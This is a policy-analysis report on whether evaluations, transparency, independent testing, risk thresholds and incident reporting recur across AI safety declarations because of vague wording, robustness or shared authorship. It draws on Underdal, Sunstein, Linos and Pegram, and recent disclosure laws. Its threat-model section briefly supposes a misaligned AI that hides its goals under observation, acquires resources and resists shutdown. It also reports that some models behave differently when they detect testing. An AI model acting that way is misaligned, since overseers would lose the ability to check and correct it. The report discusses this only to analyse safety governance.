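# Do safety measures recur across AI consensus documents because they are vague?

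## The documents, the measures they share and three explanations

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and groups of scientists have issued joint texts about AI safety. These include declarations by heads of government, promises by companies, and statements and research agendas that scientists drafted at conferences. In this report, a "consensus document" is any text in which several states, companies or experts jointly endorse statements about AI safety. Most of these documents concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence.

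The people who sign these documents disagree about how AI might do harm and how likely the harm is. For example, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI systems within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but worry because the damage would be so great. Yet the same few measures recur in the documents: developers should test their models, disclose what they know about them and let outsiders check. Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, saw room for agreement on evaluation and incident reporting even among countries that regulate AI differently.

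Perhaps these measures make sense whatever danger one fears. Or perhaps the words are loose enough for anybody to sign.

### The documents

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed it, as did the European Union. In this political declaration, the countries "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage" but take on no legal duty.

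At the next summit, in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to this voluntary text, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it tests its most capable models and responds to the results. In a separate statement at the summit, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

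Scientists have their own series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in October 2023. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua University, 2026) lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Chinese and Western researchers sign the resulting statements, which have no legal force. The two most relevant here are the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing in March 2024, and the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September.

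The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. More than a hundred people from 11 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss the first version. A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries and led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). They describe it as a scientific consensus on what to research and "not a policy document".

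Two declarations followed in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page appeal to companies, governments and the members of the United Nations. Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed it. On 9 November nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as a "diplomatic statement". Neither China nor the United States signed either declaration. The Paris signatories "commit" to several things, but the text contains no penalty for failing to act.

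### Five recurring measures

An evaluation is any systematic test of an AI system's abilities, behaviour or effects. The term is broad enough to cover benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks; red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave; and uplift studies, which compare how well people manage a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Transparency means that a developer discloses something about its models, their risks or its own safety practices to people outside the company, whether the public, a government or an auditor.

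Three more measures recur nearly as often. Independent evaluation is evaluation by someone other than the developer. A risk threshold usually means a level of risk or capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Incident reporting means routinely telling others when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it.

| Document | Evaluations | Transparency | Independent evaluation | Risk thresholds | Incident reporting |
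|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| IDAIS Beijing, Mar 2024 | yes | no | no | yes, for registering models | no |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | yes | yes | yes, "as appropriate" | yes | no |
| IDAIS Venice, Sept 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | research topic | research topic | research topic | research topic | research topic |
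| Singapore Consensus 2026 | research topic | research topic | research topic | research topic | research topic |
| Call for Control, Sept 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes, for convening states | yes |
| Paris Declaration, Nov 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Evaluations appear in all eight texts and transparency in seven. The exception is the Beijing statement, whose signatories wanted something similar, registration that would give governments "visibility" into advanced models. Incident reporting appears in none of the three texts from before September 2024 and in all five since. The Seoul companies had made a similar promise, to encourage outsiders to report "issues and vulnerabilities", but that covers flaws found in a model rather than accidents.

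Documents marked "yes" for the same measure in the table can differ in what that measure involves. Thresholds are the clearest case. The companies at Seoul promised to name a level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. In the Beijing statement, a threshold is the point where a developer has to register a model with its government. In the Call for Control, it is the point where an international institution would bring states together to talk. A company could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

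The Singapore rows need a separate discount as evidence of agreement, because a scientist can want more research on how to report incidents without agreeing that anyone should be required to report them.

### Threat models

A threat model describes how AI could cause a catastrophe, including who or what does the damage, the steps involved and the abilities required. Two examples show how much threat models can differ.

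Suppose a few terrorists want to release a dangerous pathogen but lack the training, so they use an AI model to guide them through the laboratory work. The model follows their instructions, and only the humans intend harm. The main question is how much the model adds to what the group could have done alone. Useful defences include removing the relevant knowledge from training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such misuse is a current concern, since several developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, as Bengio and colleagues noted.

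Now suppose nobody means any harm. A company trains a system to carry out long projects by itself, and training leaves it "misaligned", meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. The system behaves well under observation, gains access to money and computers, and resists being shut down until its makers have no clear way to regain control. Filtering biology out of the training data would do little about this. The makers would want to test whether the system tends to deceive its overseers, but this is difficult because a capable model may recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier models already behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

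The countries at Bletchley named two dangers, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". The 2026 Singapore text uses "threat models" more narrowly in its cybersecurity passage, defining them as the ways attackers might use AI, which leaves out the second danger. The wider sense, covering both dangers, is more useful here because the puzzle is that someone who fears only terrorists and someone who fears only a misaligned system can both sign a text in favour of evaluations.

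### Three explanations

According to the vagueness explanation, a measure recurs because its wording lets signatories mean different things by it. A company may take "evaluation" to mean the tests its own staff run before a release, a government may take it to mean tests in a state laboratory, and a worried scientist may take it to mean a test that stops the release if the model fails. All three can sign without giving anything up. The texts offer some support for this. The countries at Bletchley encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" and let whoever does the disclosing decide what suits the context. The scientists in Beijing wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a figure anyone could check, and neither the Seoul companies nor the signatories of the two 2026 declarations adopted it. That is also suggestive, but the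 demand was expensive as well as exact, so we can't tell which deterred them. If vagueness is the main reason measures recur, agreement should shrink as the wording becomes more definite.

The robustness explanation, which is kinder to the signatories, is that a measure recurs because it helps under many different threat models, so people can back it without settling which danger is real. Whether one fears terrorists or a misaligned system, it helps to know what a model can do before millions of people use it. Bengio and colleagues make a claim of this sort directly. They go through seven policy areas, from child safety to loss of control, and then list directions that cut across all of them, including agreed risk thresholds, secure arrangements for outside evaluators and shared incident reporting. This is the considered view of a large and varied group, but they assert it in a few lines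 and do not test it. They also give another reason the measures might be popular. They write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing results serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", much as Boeing and Airbus can share safety information and remain rivals. A measure that barely affects signatories' competitive position will attract support whether or not it does much good. The robustness explanation therefore needs evidence that people with different fears still back a measure once it is spelled out, and that the spelled-out version works against more than one danger.

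The documents may also resemble one another because the same people wrote them or because the drafters copied from other documents. This is the shared-source explanation. Three of the four founders of IDAIS sat on the planning committee for the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and all four sat on the steering committee in 2026. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science from which both Singapore texts draw. The 2025 version also drew on earlier agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British and American governments' technical institutes. There is similar overlap among governments and companies. The Paris Declaration cites the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control by name. Five of the nine governments that signed in Paris had signed the Call seven weeks earlier, and five of the nine companies had made the Seoul commitments.

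The eight consensus documents have so much common ancestry that they amount to fewer than eight independent judgements. However, copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris signatories cited both the Seoul commitments and the Call, which contain thresholds, yet their own text has none. If shared sources explain why a measure recurs, it should appear much less often in documents written by people who had no contact with this circle.

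These explanations can all be true of the same measure, each at a different stage of drafting. A scientist might propose independent evaluation because it helps against several dangers, the next group of drafters might borrow the idea, and a diplomat might add "where appropriate" so that the companies will sign. The importance of each explanation may also vary by measure. For example, transparency might recur more because of its loose wording, and incident reporting more because it is useful.

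### What hangs on the answer

The organisers of these documents want widely shared proposals to influence research and policy. On its website, the Singapore Conference on AI (2025) introduced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by arguing that the field needs research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable", and that these should come first. Bengio and colleagues hope that their consensus will inform research funding and help develop policy frameworks. In Paris, the signatories listed three "areas of consensus" and then promised to speed up work on "these priorities".

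Governments have begun to act on measures from the list. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who had signed the Call for Control, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). He argued that the lessons of a serious incident should reach other countries and companies, rather than relying on how many documents mention the idea. That reason applies to almost any kind of incident.

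The three explanations lead to different advice for a foundation deciding what to fund or a legislator drafting a bill. If robustness explains most of the recurrence, both can go ahead with evaluations and incident reporting before experts agree on which catastrophe to expect. If the documents mostly share a source, eight endorsements should count for about as much as two or three. If the agreement is mostly verbal, a legislator who copies "transparency" into a bill still has to decide who must disclose what, to whom and by when, and may find that the signatories never agreed on those details.

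## How vague wording produces agreement, and how to detect it

A text can name a measure without describing it. The wording "Developers should evaluate their models" is abstract, meaning it leaves open who does what, when, how and with what consequence. Concrete wording settles most of those points, so an outsider could check whether a signatory has complied. An example is "Each developer will give government testers access to every new model for 30 days before release, and will publish what they find."

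### Four ways to leave things open

Philosophers call a term vague if it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people tend to call any abstract formulation vague. A man who is 1.8 metres tall, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further investigation will settle the matter. "Frontier model" is vague in this sense. The Paris Declaration, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that "frontier models transcend national borders". The leading companies' newest models clearly qualify and a spelling checker clearly doesn't, but a model eight months behind the best could go either way. Asking the signatories what they meant might not help, because they may have had no exact boundary in mind. Somebody has to draw a line, perhaps at a certain amount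 of computing power used in training.

Unlike a vague word, an ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as "bat" does. "Transparency" can mean that a company tells outsiders about its models, or that people can look inside a model to see why it gave a particular answer. A company could offer either without the other. If two signatories have different meanings in mind, they have not agreed on anything, though a single question would reveal the misunderstanding.

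A general term has one clear meaning but gives little detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says they will visit "one of my sisters". The phrase is clear, but the listener doesn't know which city the speaker will visit. "Evaluation" is general in the same way, since it covers both a month of red-teaming and an afternoon with one benchmark. A company that runs only the benchmark has literally kept a promise to evaluate.

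Finally, a hedge is a qualifier that lets a signatory decide whether a commitment applies. The companies at Seoul attached "as appropriate" to independent evaluation. A hedge can undo even exact wording. For example, a developer that promises testers 30 days with every new model "where appropriate" can decide that it is never appropriate.

The vagueness explanation covers all four. For "evaluation", generality probably matters most. The signatories agree that some kind of test should take place, but this may be much less than readers assume.

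### How three signatories can agree on a word

Suppose a company, a government and a group of scientists are negotiating a joint text. All three favour evaluations, and they consider four arrangements.

| Concrete reading of "evaluation" | Company | Government | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's staff test the model and report to its board | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| A government laboratory tests the model and keeps the results secret | accepts | accepts | rejects |
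| Outside researchers test the model and publish the results | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Outside researchers test the model and can stop its release | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The company doesn't want rivals to read the results. The government won't take a company's word that its own product is safe, and it doesn't want private researchers to decide what goes on sale. The scientists reject anything secret. Every row contains a rejection, so the three parties can't all sign any of the four arrangements. Yet all three can sign "we will evaluate advanced models", because each accepts two of the arrangements and would count either one as keeping the promise.

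Parties can agree on a concrete text only if there is at least one reading they all accept, but they can agree on a vague word if each accepts some reading of it, even if those readings differ. The second condition is much easier to meet, and the gap widens as more parties join. Suppose there are four readings and each signatory has an independent 50% chance of accepting each one. With *n* signatories, the chance that at least one reading suits everybody is 1 − (1 − 0.5ⁿ)⁴, while the chance that each signatory accepts at least one reading is (1 − 0.5⁴)ⁿ. These chances are 41% and 82% for three signatories, and 0.4% and 52% for ten. Real signatories' preferences overlap more than this, and hosts tend to invite parties who are likely to sign, so the actual gap is probably smaller. Even so, one should expect looser wording in a text that 28 countries have to approve than in one written by three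 professors.

This depends on the signatories expecting to apply their own readings. If the company thought a court would hold it to the last row of the table, it would refuse to sign the bare word too. Loose wording should therefore produce the most agreement in voluntary declarations, where nobody has the authority to settle what the words mean. A company facing a bill with fines has a good reason to ask what the wording requires.

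### Precise but weak agreements

The three parties could also agree on a proposal that is precise but weak. For example, it could require the company to run at least one test of its choice on each new model and publish the date of the test. Anyone could check whether the company had complied. If all three parties prefer this proposal to no agreement, they can sign it. It would then be a lowest common denominator, the most that every party will accept.

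The political scientist Arild Underdal described the general pattern, which he called the law of the least ambitious program, in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz recount in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that Underdal assumed international decisions need everyone's consent and states act rationally and care only about their own gains. If states also judge a proposal purely on its merits, without side payments or pressure, joint action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

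Underdal's law is about weak agreements, not vague ones. Hovi and Sprinz count a program as more ambitious if it involves more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more authority for an international body. Underdal's reasoning implies that a consensus document will require little of its most reluctant signatory, but we can't infer from it whether the drafters will achieve this with a small, exact promise or a grand, loose one. So a measure that recurs in concrete form may still be weak.

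Underdal later restricted the veto to "pivotal" parties, those without whom the agreement cannot work. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect even though the United States had repudiated it. Similarly, the wording of the two 2026 AI declarations did not have to satisfy China or the United States, since neither signed. Leaving out a reluctant party lets the others promise more, but the agreement then covers fewer of the developers who matter.

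Hovi and Sprinz add two further limits. Many international bodies vote by majority, although in one database of environmental agreements, 79% of the decision rules recorded in practice were unanimity or consensus. Where an existing rule stays in force unless everyone agrees to change it, the most enthusiastic party can veto any attempt to weaken it. Neither limit matters much for AI declarations, which bind only their signatories and replace no binding rule.

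The order of proposals could matter more. Suppose one party wants an ambitious text and another wants a mild one, but both prefer either text to none. Whichever text comes up first, the party that likes it less can reject it and expect the other party to accept the alternative. The mild text can therefore pass because the ambitious one was proposed first, so a weak text does not prove that its signatories would have refused a stronger one.

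### The case for leaving things open

Negotiators may have good reasons to leave issues unsettled. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1995) pointed out that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with very different views to show each other respect.

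People can also agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguished agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, from agreement on particular practices. He argued that agreement on abstractions is crucial to making a constitution, because people who disagree sharply about what is right would otherwise never finish one.

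Sunstein's two kinds of agreement closely match two explanations of why AI safety measures recur. The vagueness explanation describes signatories who agree on the word "evaluation" but not on any particular test. The robustness explanation describes signatories who agree that outside testers should get 30 days with each model, even though one fears terrorists and another fears a misaligned system. Anyone who cites Sunstein to defend a declaration still has to find out which kind of agreement it contains.

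A second argument for loose wording is that technology changes. *Convergent Flexibility* (2021) argues that trying to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. The article distinguishes "divergent" flexibility, which leads to disputes, from "convergent" flexibility, which helps the law keep up. This seems right for AI. If the countries at Bletchley had listed particular benchmarks in 2023, they would probably now be recommending tests that today's models pass easily, whereas the word "evaluation" can still cover tests invented later.

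However, a constitution has courts to interpret it. As judges decide cases, "freedom of speech" gradually acquires a definite meaning that binds even people who would have preferred a different one. AI declarations have no such court, so legislatures, standards bodies or the signatories themselves have to fill in the details, and they can do so in incompatible ways or not at all. Loose wording is most defensible when the signatories have also agreed on who will make it definite, and by when.

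### What states did with firm and flexible wording

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied whether a loose clause, included because negotiators can't agree on a firm one, still moves signatories toward its goal. They used the Paris Principles of 1991, which are unrelated to the Paris Declaration on AI. The Principles, which have no legal force, call on every country to create a national human rights institution, an independent agency that monitors human rights and advises on legislation.

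Such comparisons are usually unreliable because negotiators reserve firm language for things that governments find easy. If governments then comply with the firm clauses, the wording may not be the reason. The Paris Principles largely avoid this problem because their drafters worked in a hurry. Fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met for three days, and hardly anyone expected a document to result. Participants from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines drafted one behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993. The drafters knew little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, officials who investigate individual complaints against the state, so features typical of those offices were often worded weakly or left out.

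Linos and Pegram identified 22 safeguards that such an institution might have, such as the power to compel testimony. The Principles recommend eight of them in firm language, which is precise, compulsory and unconditional, and nine in flexible language, which is vague, optional or conditional and often uses "may" instead of "shall". The drafters left out the other five. A second legal scholar independently sorted the safeguards and agreed on 21 of the 22.

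The researchers also checked whether the firmly worded safeguards were just easier to introduce. Institutions that predated the Principles had, on average, 63% of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64% of those that received flexible wording. Thirty-six experts rated the two groups almost equally difficult to introduce, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. The experts rated the firmly worded safeguards somewhat more important, but they were surveyed two decades after the meeting, and the Principles may have influenced their opinions.

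Linos and Pegram then looked at which safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had at their founding. Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated chance of having a given safeguard was 74% if the Principles recommended it firmly and 55% if they did not mention it. Recommending a safeguard in flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with not mentioning it. The next table gives their estimates for institutions founded before and after the meeting.

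| Wording and type of state | Before the Principles | After the Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

Democracies seem to have ignored the flexible clauses. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for their institutions but feared powerful ones, so they adopted the safeguards that monitors could easily check and skimped on the rest. Politicians can also use a flexible clause to defend an omission, as one did in Chile, by then a democracy. In 2009 its government created an institution without the power to receive individual complaints, a power that other Latin American institutions had. A minister said that the Paris Principles did not make this power indispensable.

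The fall among authoritarian states is the least certain result, because it compares different countries before and after 1991 and includes only 30 of them. Linos and Pegram also accept that the finding on flexible clauses may not apply to agreements that states negotiate more carefully. A network of peer institutions reinforced the firm wording by giving "A" grades to those with all the firmly recommended safeguards, so a firm clause in an AI declaration may achieve less if nobody grades the signatories.

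Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence for one benefit of flexible wording: China, Iran and Pakistan might have set up institutions sooner if the firm clauses had been looser. Negotiators who loosen a clause may therefore gain participants but lose much of its effect on those who would have joined anyway. The Seoul companies attached "as appropriate" to their promise of independent evaluation, which on this evidence could make the promise closer to leaving evaluation out than to committing to it.

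### How much recurrence should change one's mind

A simple calculation shows why the wording of a recurring measure matters. Suppose we start with even odds that a measure is robust, then learn that it recurs in consensus documents. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the new odds depend on how likely this recurrence would be if the measure were robust, compared with how likely it would be if the measure were not.

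Take an abstract measure first. If robust, it would very likely recur, say with probability 0.9. But it would probably recur even if it were not robust, because signatories can read it as they please. Call that probability 0.8. The chance that the measure is robust, given that it recurs, is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%.

The evidence has hardly moved the odds. Now take a concrete measure. Even a robust one will often fail to recur, because somebody will object to the details, so let the probability be 0.6. If the measure is not robust, people with different fears have little reason to unite behind it, and the probability might be 0.1. The result is

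0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%.

These figures are illustrative, and the argument depends on the ratio between the two probabilities rather than their exact values. The ratio is about 1.1 for the abstract measure and 6 for the concrete one. If nearly any harmless-sounding phrase would get into a declaration, recurrence is very weak evidence of whether the phrase describes something useful.

Suppose a measure has a 0.9 chance of appearing in any single document if the hypothesis being tested is true, and a 0.8 chance if it is false. Eight independent appearances would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 72%. But the documents are not independent. Waibel, in *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements*, observes that states use language that "has stood the test of time". If the eight appearances amount to two or three independent ones, the probability rises only to 56–59%.

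Precision does not guarantee strong evidence either. A value of 0.1 is reasonable if signatories would usually reject a concrete measure that was not robust, as they might if it were burdensome. But they might well accept an easy measure, such as publishing the date of a test, whatever they thought of its merits. If an easy measure would recur with probability 0.5 even when it is not robust, the probability that a recurring measure is robust falls from 86% to 55%. Recurrence is therefore most persuasive when a measure is concrete and burdensome enough that a sceptic would have refused it.

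### Four tests

One can check the vagueness and robustness explanations against real measures in four ways. None of them detects copying.

The specification test checks whether people who endorse a measure in the abstract still endorse it once someone spells it out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a girl who knows only African elephants says that no elephant can be domesticated, then becomes less sure when she learns that India has another species. A company may likewise endorse evaluations, then reconsider when it learns that the word covers tests that could stop a release.

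Support can also fall because some people sincerely want outside testing but think 30 days is too short, so it is best to try several concrete versions. If each attracts a different set of supporters, as in the example of the company, the government and the scientists, there was a disagreement behind the abstract word. If one version keeps nearly everyone, the agreement was real. Surveys that put abstract and concrete statements to the same experts allow the most direct comparison.

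The reading test compares what signatories write on their own, such as a company's safety framework or a country's laws. Differences are evidence of vagueness only if they conflict. A company that tests for help with bioweapons and one that tests for help with cyberattacks might each be willing to add the other's test. But if one company treats a bad result as advice to its managers and another treats it as a reason to cancel the release, they never agreed on what an evaluation is for.

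The behaviour test concerns what signatories do after they sign. Linos and Pegram's results suggest that behaviour will diverge most where the wording is flexible. But inaction is hard to interpret, because a signatory may have understood the commitment and broken it. A company that admits to missing a deadline understood the promise as everyone else did, whereas one that publishes nothing and maintains that it has complied is relying on a different reading. The obvious place to apply the test is the record of the companies that made commitments at the White House and in Seoul.

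The threat-model test checks whether a concrete version of a measure would help against more than one danger. It is the most direct test of robustness, since signatories could agree on an exact measure, describe it in the same terms and carry it out faithfully, all because they fear the same thing. An uplift study on pathogens, for example, is valuable to someone worried about terrorists but reveals little about whether a system would deceive its overseers.

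This test means little unless the measure is concrete. The word "evaluation" covers a different assessment for each danger, which is the only reason evaluation appears to help against all of them.

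## Transparency, from ethics principles to disclosure laws

Transparency has the longest documented history of the five recurring measures. Companies and governments were promising it years before the Bletchley summit, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since backed it with deadlines and fines. If safety measures recur because they are vague, the early agreement on transparency should have shrunk as the wording became more specific.

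### Eighty-four guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) investigated whether published guidelines on ethical AI agreed with one another. No database of these guidelines existed, so they searched in stages. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collected such guidelines, 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", 17 through citations in the documents they already had, and 12 more by 23 April 2019, while the analysis was under way. They included a document if an institution had issued it in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, its title or description referred to AI or something closely related, and it took a moral position on what people should do.

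Of the 84 documents that qualified, companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. A total of 34 came from the United States and the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

One researcher tagged every relevant passage with a short label, and two researchers then sorted the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles into eleven groups. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents (87%), followed by justice and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all of them.

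Jobin and colleagues put "explainability", "interpretability", "communication" and "disclosure" under transparency, so their 87% figure mixes both meanings of the word, disclosing information and building models that people can understand. The figure therefore shows that most issuers wanted something about AI to be more visible, but not that they agreed on a measure.

Among the guidelines calling for more disclosure by developers, some named source code, and others named the use of data, the system's limitations, the people responsible for it or the money invested in it. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some cited legal reasons or the need to win trust, and a few linked it to democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups proposing audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. This fits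 the vagueness explanation well, since each group seems to have interpreted "transparency" in the way that suited its own work.

Jobin and colleagues also think transparency may top the list partly for a reason closer to the robustness explanation. On one view, transparency is a condition that helps or hinders other principles, rather than an ethical principle itself. People worried about discrimination, privacy or physical safety all need information about a system.

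Other reviews also found that transparency was common, though the percentages sometimes differed. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and found "transparency, openness" in 15 of them, or 68%. He used a narrower heading than Jobin's team and chose different documents. Corrêa and colleagues later reviewed 200 guidelines, more than twice as many as Jobin's team, and transparency again ranked first. These reviews shared many well-known documents, so they confirm the count but add little independent evidence of agreement.

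### Mittelstadt's objection

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that such counts were no reason to celebrate. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally disagree about what they require. Two companies can both endorse fairness and discover that they disagree about what it requires only when they try to build something. Until then, he wrote, shared principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement".

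He compared AI with medicine, where broad principles do seem to guide behaviour. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have centuries of professional norms. They also have ethics committees and licensing boards that turn principles into rules and punish those who break them. AI developers had little of this. Signing a code therefore placed no burden on a developer and could improve its reputation, and it gave policymakers "a reason not to pursue new regulation". If he was right about the effect on policymakers, agreeing on vague principles delays agreement on concrete rules.

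The evidence he cited on codes of conduct is stronger than the evidence on delay. One study found that the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, though codes did help where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Neither study shows that codes discourage legislators from acting.

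Transparency may also be an easier case than fairness. Two definitions of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together, but a company can publish its model's limitations and also say who is responsible for the model. Most of the disclosures in the 84 guidelines could be combined into one list. The serious conflicts are over what a company may keep secret and who decides that.

The usual reply is that principles are a first step towards rules. Mittelstadt partly agrees, saying that ethics initiatives can focus public debate on a common set of issues. His example of medicine also supports the reply. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. In both later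 cases, people wrote more specific rules after a scandal had shown what the general ones failed to prevent.

Green made a related argument about technology companies in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), writing that almost everybody now favours ethics, so the contest is over what the word entails "and who gets to define it". Legislators have since taken over from the companies some of the work of defining transparency.

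### What the declarations promised

Many earlier guidelines called for transparency so that people could understand decisions a computer made about them. The Bletchley Declaration instead encourages "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. But it hedges this request with "context-appropriate" and specifies no audience, date or type of document.

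The companies at Seoul settled more of this six months later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to tell the public how it was carrying out its other commitments. They exempted information that would increase risk, and commercially sensitive information if revealing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether it applied the commercial exception fairly, because only the company knows what it withheld.

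The Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more specific about what to disclose. Developers commit to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The phrase "where appropriate" appears later in the same sentence, but it qualifies independent evaluation, not disclosure. The governments and companies also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. However, the signatories set no date for any of this, so a developer could disclose a known risk a year after releasing the model and still meet the commitment. They have also yet to design the format.

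The wording did not get steadily firmer, since the Seoul text has a deadline that the Paris text lacks. Fewer governments signed in Paris than at Bletchley, as one would expect if firmer wording discourages governments from signing. But the Paris text also covers shutdown mechanisms, legal responsibility and compliance with safety standards, and any of these could have kept a government from signing.

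### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA archives the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, available from the New York State Senate, follows SB 53 closely.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than frontier models, but one chapter sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet those duties. They may sign the code or comply with the Act in another way.

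| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must disclose** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; most safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| **To the public** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Same, but the framework must go into "detail" | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and risk reports if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
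| **To officials** | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule; also a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Technical documentation on request; under the code, the full framework and a risk report on each model |
| **When the model report is due** | By release | By release | Under the code, normally before release |
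| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
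| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The American laws specify nearly everything that the declarations left open: who must publish which document, when, and what the penalty is for failing to do so. Both also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that redacts part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

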